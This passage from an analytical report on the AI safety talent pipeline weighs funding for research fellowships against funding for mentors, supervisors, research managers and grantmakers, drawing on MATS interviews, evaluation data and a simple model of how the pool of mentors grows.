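Horizon's 35 placements would be enough for fewer than 2% of the 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026. Placing a tenth of them would require six or seven organisations of Horizon's size. US Tech Force nominally has far more places. If one in 20 went to people from AI safety programmes, that would be 50 jobs, but there is no evidence that the share is one in 20 rather than one in 200, which would be five.

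Governments outside the United States, think tanks and the ordinary civil service also hire people from the field, but there is no good count of how many. Based on the available figures, policy employers could probably take tens of new research graduates a year, and perhaps one or two hundred if Tech Force is open to hiring them. There may be more posts than graduates who could do the work well.

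Universities might take more graduates, but this is less certain. If each doctoral centre admitted 12 people a year, a tenth of the research fellows would fill 17 to 21 centres. After five years, those centres would have 1,000 to 1,250 doctoral students, about as many people as McAleese counted in the whole field. Individual professors could supervise some of these students without any new centre.

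Many fellows are students, so some of those doctorates are already under way. A student who goes back to finish a degree isn't using a new place. The useful figure would be how many graduates without a university place could get a funded one, which is unknown.

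## Moving money from training to mentorship and hiring

A doctoral student gets a supervisor paid by the university, but at an AI safety organisation, supervision falls to senior researchers, and the field has few of them. That shortage is the main argument for spending additional money on supervisors and employers rather than on more fellowship places.

### What employers told MATS

The main evidence comes from John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked for AI companies, nonprofits, safety businesses, think tanks, government bodies and foundations. Most led a team or programme, or had founded an organisation.

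They said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the supervision drops. An employer may therefore have money to hire someone but nobody with time to supervise them. It then hires only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own problems and contribute straight away. A bad hire would waste scarce supervision, so employers also want good evidence before they commit. They trust their own experience of working with someone, or the word of a colleague whose standards they know, much more than credentials, interviews or even publications.

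On this account, fellowships are valuable to employers because they let somebody watch a candidate work for several months. A few large organisations, however, had enough senior staff to take on more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits, which more supervisors wouldn't change.

Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions and mostly doesn't report how many interviewees made each point. MATS chose the organisations, and fewer of the interviews were about governance. Employers may also find it easier to blame a shortage of supervisors than their own pay or hiring methods. MATS also has a stake in the findings, since it runs a fellowship and the report ends by asking for donations. The finding that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring suits MATS, but the shortage of supervisors is less convenient, because critics can use it to argue against larger cohorts.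 *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about supervisors, but it relies heavily on Teichman's study and warns that much of its information comes from Kidd and MATS.

### What AI does to the demand for juniors

Teichman sorts researchers into three types. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) drew these types from an earlier round of 31 interviews.

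| Type | What they do | Demand in early 2024 | What employers expected in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly, usually within an existing line of research | High at AI companies and small organisations | Less demand as AI does more of the routine work |
| Connector | Links theory to experiments and opens new lines of research | Low, since most small organisations already pursue their founder's idea | More demand within two years |
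| Amplifier | Understands research but is best at managing people and projects, or at communicating | High at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | More demand, especially in governance |

Employers still mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but AI tools were changing the skills an Iterator needs. Some teams at frontier companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were starting to let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers get much more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code and can explain what is wrong with it. Juniors often accept bad code that somebody has to rewrite later. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and one of those years has passed.

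AI raises the level of skill juniors need while taking over the tasks they used to learn from. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), drawing on a conversation with Kidd, predicts that employers will depend more on experienced managers who can check AI-generated work and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

A shift in demand towards Connectors would be awkward for the ordinary research fellowship. According to yams and colleagues, a programme can produce a useful Iterator fairly quickly by giving someone with technical ability a problem and a community. A Connector takes much longer to develop, because the skill comes from reading widely and arguing with other researchers, and inexperienced Connectors tend to contribute little. One employer said there were already many "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. If demand really is moving towards Connectors,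 a funder should probably pay for fewer, longer places.

The forecast may be wrong, though. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about how needs would change. When a reader asked how well that year's findings had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

A hypothetical organisation has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors. It already has six juniors and money for four more posts. Of its 300 applicants, 60 could do good research after a year of supervision. Only four could work alone from the first day, and all four accept better offers elsewhere. The organisation fills none of the posts and tells its funder that it can't find people, while the 60 conclude that there are no jobs. Another 60 trainable applicants would not lead to any more hires,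 but one more supervisor would let the organisation hire three of the trainable applicants it already has.

MATS's admissions show something similar. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take, but MATS made only 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. With more places, it could perhaps have admitted 50% more people without going below what mentors would accept. Yet MATS had accepted only 27% of prospective mentors for the previous cohort. Many people are willing to mentor, but MATS doesn't think most of them are the right people for it.

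### Giving employers better evidence

Several proposals in Teichman's report would make hiring less risky. In one, mentors would complete a standard evaluation at the end of each fellowship, rating the fellow's speed, communication, independence and research taste (the ability to pick promising problems). Employers give little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant", but they trust references from AI safety researchers whose standards they know. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 21 respondents named a mentor's reference among the ways the programme had helped them, compared with 32 who named improved skills.

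Separate ratings on a reference form may give an employer less information than they appear to. MATS mentors already rate fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* (2026) found that a single factor, which it interprets as overall quality, explained 60 to 69% of the variation in these ratings. This looks like a halo effect, in which a mentor who is impressed by someone's experiments also gives them high marks for everything else. An employer might not be able to tell from the form whether a brilliant experimenter can work alone.

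Ratings are also hard to compare. MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts of applicants, reports average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of the four cohorts before summer 2026. These averages don't fit Kidd's 2025 claim that ratings had consistently improved, nor do they support Habryka's view that fellows had become weaker. Mentors may be comparing fellows with others in the same cohort. It would help if mentors also compared each fellow with everyone else they had supervised. Even then, they would be tempted to give higher ratings once jobs depended on the ratings.

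Still, the alternatives, such as application forms, tests and references, look worse. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts. MATS's coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, though this may be partly because most of those admitted had high scores. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that mentors rated fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation slightly higher (7.65 compared with 7.31), but the reference didn't improve predictions once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account.

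MATS also grades a research plan that fellows write during the programme. According to MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026), the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 to 0.06 over three cohorts, and the grades hardly predicted later publications. All this supports the employers' belief that they need to see people work, although nobody has published a comparison of mentors' ratings with fellows' later job performance.

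Some employers therefore want four-week work trials, which they think would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as a fellowship does. A mentor who supervises three people at a time could assess nine in twelve weeks instead of three, so assessing four or five times as many would require mentors to spend less time on each. Candidates would produce little research, and many couldn't leave a job for a month unless they had a good chance of an offer. A trial also wouldn't provide a supervisor for anyone hired.

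Other employers want to observe people for longer, because three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Both views can be right, since four weeks may be enough to rule someone out but not to show that they can work alone. MATS already offers an extension of 6 to 12 months. About 75% of fellows continue into it, and it accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend at MATS. Because MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension, employers can learn much more from a fellow's work during it than from the fact that they were accepted.

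### Research managers, codebases and recruiters

Research managers address the shortage of supervision more directly. They can take over planning, scheduling, morale and getting papers finished, while the mentor decides what is worth researching. 80,000 Hours notes that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. The role is hard to fill because it requires people skills, management experience and some knowledge of the research, and most people with that knowledge would rather do research themselves.

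*Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, a 2026 post by someone who had managed six research groups on a training programme, suggests that researchers without a full-time job take a three-month contract as a research manager. A manager would typically look after five groups, each with one mentor and three or four trainees. Managers see how several mentors work and get to know 15 to 20 trainees, but the job interrupts their own research and can be emotionally tiring. The post recommends it mainly to people who already have a first-author paper. These contracts would give some of the surplus graduates work that eases the shortage of supervision, though they couldn't replace a senior researcher's judgement.

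The measured benefit to mentors is modest. In winter 2023–24, the median MATS mentor reported getting 10% more done because of research management and valued it at $3,000. At that rate, a manager who supports five mentors is worth $15,000 to them. Three months' pay for a manager would be about $26,000 at $105,000 a year, the lowest base salary Kairos now offers generalists. The benefit to trainees would have to make up the difference, which seems plausible because they probably need a manager more than their mentors do.

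Research managers who help fellowship mentors take more trainees add to the number of people looking for jobs, whereas those who work for employers let senior staff take on more juniors. Research managers can also support researchers who have no line manager. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing extreme suffering, advertised in its 2026 *Open Position* for someone to do this for its affiliated researchers. That kind of support would suit some of the independent researchers among MATS's alumni, who may have nobody checking their work.

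Teichman's report also suggests giving fellows access to a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, where they would propose changes, learn to navigate other people's code, and coordinate with other engineers. In 2024, yams and colleagues reported that many developers would struggle in the huge codebases of leading AI companies. Practice should help, especially if fellows also learn to review code written by AI. It wouldn't give them a way into the companies' jobs putting safety methods into production, because those mostly go to existing engineers and outsiders can't study the work. Someone senior would also have to maintain the codebase and check the fellows' changes, which would take up the same scarce senior time.

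Better recruiters could find good candidates whom nobody in the field knows. In summer 2026, Coefficient Giving advertised several posts for recruiters, including headhunters, and offered $5,000 for a successful referral. But recruiting a supervisor from another AI safety organisation just moves the shortage to that organisation. The field gains a supervisor only if the recruit comes from outside it or wasn't supervising anyone before.

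### Recruiting people in mid-career

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests recruiting experienced people from other industries. Organisers would invite people with outstanding records to a short workshop, and those who wanted to change careers would get a grant to cover the transition. They would then get help finding a senior post or be matched with a co-founder or advisers who know AI safety well.

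The model for the first step is Praxis, the weekend for champion debaters that came out of the Generator Residency. The organisers chose whom to invite based on competition results, so nobody had to apply. Participants read material beforehand and attended two days of talks and discussions. The organisers then helped interested participants with applications and suggested ways into the field.

The proposal assumes that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop would teach mid-career professionals enough about AI safety. One commenter doubted this but thought that might be enough for operations staff, who could learn the rest on the job. Another concern was that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to pursue the wrong strategy. In the 2024 interviews, yams and colleagues found that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety, which gives the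 plan some support. 80,000 Hours thinks someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference even without much direct experience of AI.

Such people could manage staff and run programmes, which would free senior researchers to supervise. They couldn't do the part of supervision that depends on research taste, which would require experienced scientists, and a weekend would only be the start of those scientists' training. Employers would also need to rely less on recommendations from people they already know, or they would reject many of the new recruits who lack them, as they do other strangers.

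### Too few people to give the money away

Someone has to investigate each grant, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, according to an estimate relayed by Żurek. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post from Coefficient Giving, estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in their first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving says that if it hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually sits in an account for another year. It often hires fewer people than planned, and it extended this round's deadline because too few people had applied.

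At $250,000 a post, $30 million would pay 120 people for a year, nearly a third of the field's estimated yearly openings. A grantmaker vacancy that holds up that much money could therefore prevent many hires, though not necessarily anything like 120, because an employer without supervisors can't turn all of the money into jobs.

The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by the claimed shortage of grantmakers, and could name five organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that could each put another $10 million to good use. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, temporarily hires people, sometimes including Alexander, to investigate for a month or two and then give away millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too. Alexander had also heard from Julian Hazell that grantmakers needed about six years' experience, and objected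 to general pleas for help that lead thousands of unsuitable people to apply.

The recruiter replied that many generalist posts suited people straight from university, and named four colleagues who had started that way. Another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Some organisations lacked money because they wanted other funders, or because their best use of more money fell below Coefficient Giving's standard. Others were waiting for someone to have time to assess them. Much of the new work involved identifying a missing organisation and finding a founder for it, which takes far longer than judging an application. The recruiter added that a team can hire only so many juniors before it needs more experienced managers, so the shortage of grantmakers is partly the same shortage of supervisors.

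Training can help a little here. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which fellows work as junior grantmakers and jointly lead investigations.

The shortage has slowed Coefficient Giving's spending less than the recruitment post might suggest. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. A grant now typically needs approval from only one person besides its lead investigator, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It still calls staff time the main limit on its work. A funder with limited staff time will find it much easier to give $70 million to an established employer than to make 700 grants of $100,000 to individual mentors.

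### Do training and mentorship compete?

People who oppose cutting fellowships usually argue that trainees later become mentors. Suppose the field has 100 mentors, each of whom takes three trainees a year. Three years after training, 5% of the trainees become mentors, and 10 mentors leave every year. Each year's 300 trainees eventually provide 15 new mentors, so the pool grows by five a year. If programmes halve their intake, each intake eventually provides only 7.5 new mentors, and the pool shrinks by 2.5 a year.

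The cut takes time to have this effect, because people trained in the previous three years are still on their way to becoming mentors. If programmes had already been running at full size, the numbers would be as follows.

| Years after the decision | Mentors with full intake | Mentors with half intake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 115 | 115 |
| 6 | 130 | 107.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 97.5 |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Three trainees per mentor matches MATS in winter 2023–24, when it had 63 trainees and 20 mentors, but by summer 2026 it had about 120 trainees and 100 mentors, or 1.2 trainees per mentor. At that ratio, 100 mentors would produce only six new mentors a year, so the pool would shrink even without a cut. Nobody has published the share of trainees who become mentors. MATS reports that 10% of its earlier alumni founded AI safety organisations, as Żurek notes,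 so assuming that 5% become mentors isn't unreasonable for MATS, but it may be much too high for shorter or part-time programmes.

The model also assumes that a cut would remove future mentors and everyone else in equal proportion. Suppose instead that future mentors are the best 5% of fellows, and that applications explain a quarter of the variation in how good fellows are. If quality follows a bell curve and programmes drop the half with the weakest applications, they lose only about one future mentor in eight. About 13 new mentors a year would still come through, more than the 10 who leave. Even if applications explain only 8% of the variation, the lowest figure in MATS's analysis, about 11 would. MATS's figures are based on mentors' ratings of fewer than 70 fellows per cohort, not on who later became a mentor, so this is only suggestive. But it means the reply is a much stronger argument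 against an indiscriminate cut than against one that removes the weakest candidates.

Halving the intake would also free supervisors' time. The 150 people who lost their places would have needed 1,800 weeks of supervision in twelve-week fellowships, enough to supervise about 37 junior employees for a 48-week working year. If at least one in five of those employees became a mentor, they would replace the 7.5 mentors a year lost to an indiscriminate cut. That is four times the rate among fellows, but it seems possible for people with a full year's employment and a supervisor.

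The savings would not quite cover all 37 posts. At MATS's rate of $39,000 per fellow for a stipend and computing, funding 150 fewer fellows saves about $5.9 million, enough for 23 posts at $250,000 each. The rest would take roughly another $3.5 million a year. A funder that expects to give more than $1 billion in 2026 could easily pay for all 37 without closing any fellowships. Training and hiring therefore compete mainly for supervisors' time, and cutting a training budget helps only if supervisors then spend that time on something more useful.

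Cutting fellowships might not free mentors to supervise junior staff. Many fellowship mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and can't use the time they save to supervise juniors at a nonprofit. Some would go back to their own research. Mentors also told MATS that gaining mentoring experience was one of the main benefits of taking fellows, so fellowships help train supervisors as well as researchers. A cut that removed the newest mentors would save their time now but leave the field with fewer people who know how to supervise.

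### When three years is too long

If AI takes over most safety research within three years, nobody who starts training now will become a mentor before then. The two pools in the table are the same size after three years. Cutting intake would therefore not reduce the number of mentors during that period, and it would free up supervision immediately.

Training fellows may still be worthwhile for the work they do themselves. Kairos has become keener on early-career training because it estimates that its best beginners take five to nine months. Someone who takes seven months would have 29 months left out of three years. But they will use those months well only if someone employs them or they can work without supervision, which employers say few juniors can do.

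This comparison assumes the same 1,800 weeks of supervision for either 150 fellows or 37 employees. Each group of fellows spends part of its twelve weeks choosing a topic and learning the methods, and then leaves, whereas employees only have to do that initial work once. On a short deadline, the employees should therefore produce more research from the same supervision. That advantage may not matter if fellowships are mainly useful for finding out who is worth hiring, but even then employers would have 150 fellows to choose from for 37 posts.

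A cut to training would reduce the supply of mentors sooner if they take less than three years to develop. Someone who manages five research groups soon after a fellowship is already doing part of a mentor's job, and AI tools may let them do more of it. If half of the new mentors were ready within a year, the field would start to have fewer mentors in the second year of a cut. But if employers are right that AI makes experienced judgement more valuable, new mentors seem more likely to be ready this early for scheduling and project management than for choosing what to research.

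### Has anyone moved the money?

No major funder or programme appears to have cut research training in 2026 to pay for supervisors. Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its support for employers, but it has also increased its support for training. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These sums total about $298 million, almost six times the $50 million it gave Kairos. The grants cover computing and other costs as well as staff, so they don't show how many juniors these organisations will supervise.

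Coefficient Giving is also encouraging grantees to offer higher salaries, which could attract supervisors from AI companies but could also make nonprofits bid against each other for the same people. In the same announcement, it launched Project Tailwind to find people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. It thinks many good candidates now work at frontier companies. If senior researchers leave those companies to start nonprofits, the nonprofits will gain people who can supervise.

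Coefficient Giving has redirected its staff's time more clearly than its money. It closed a request for funding proposals so that staff could concentrate on finding founders for organisations the field lacks. It would have preferred to do both but had too few grantmakers. In spring 2026, it set out to hire at least ten grantmakers and senior generalists, calling itself "acutely capacity-constrained".

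Kairos is hiring research managers to support less experienced mentors on SPAR while also admitting more trainees. At MATS, the number of fellows in a cohort roughly doubled between winter 2023–24 and summer 2026, while the number of mentors grew fivefold. Some of those mentors share fellows, so each fellow doesn't necessarily get more attention. Still, MATS's growth shows that a programme can add mentors much faster than trainees without reducing its intake, at least if it can recruit mentors as easily as MATS can.
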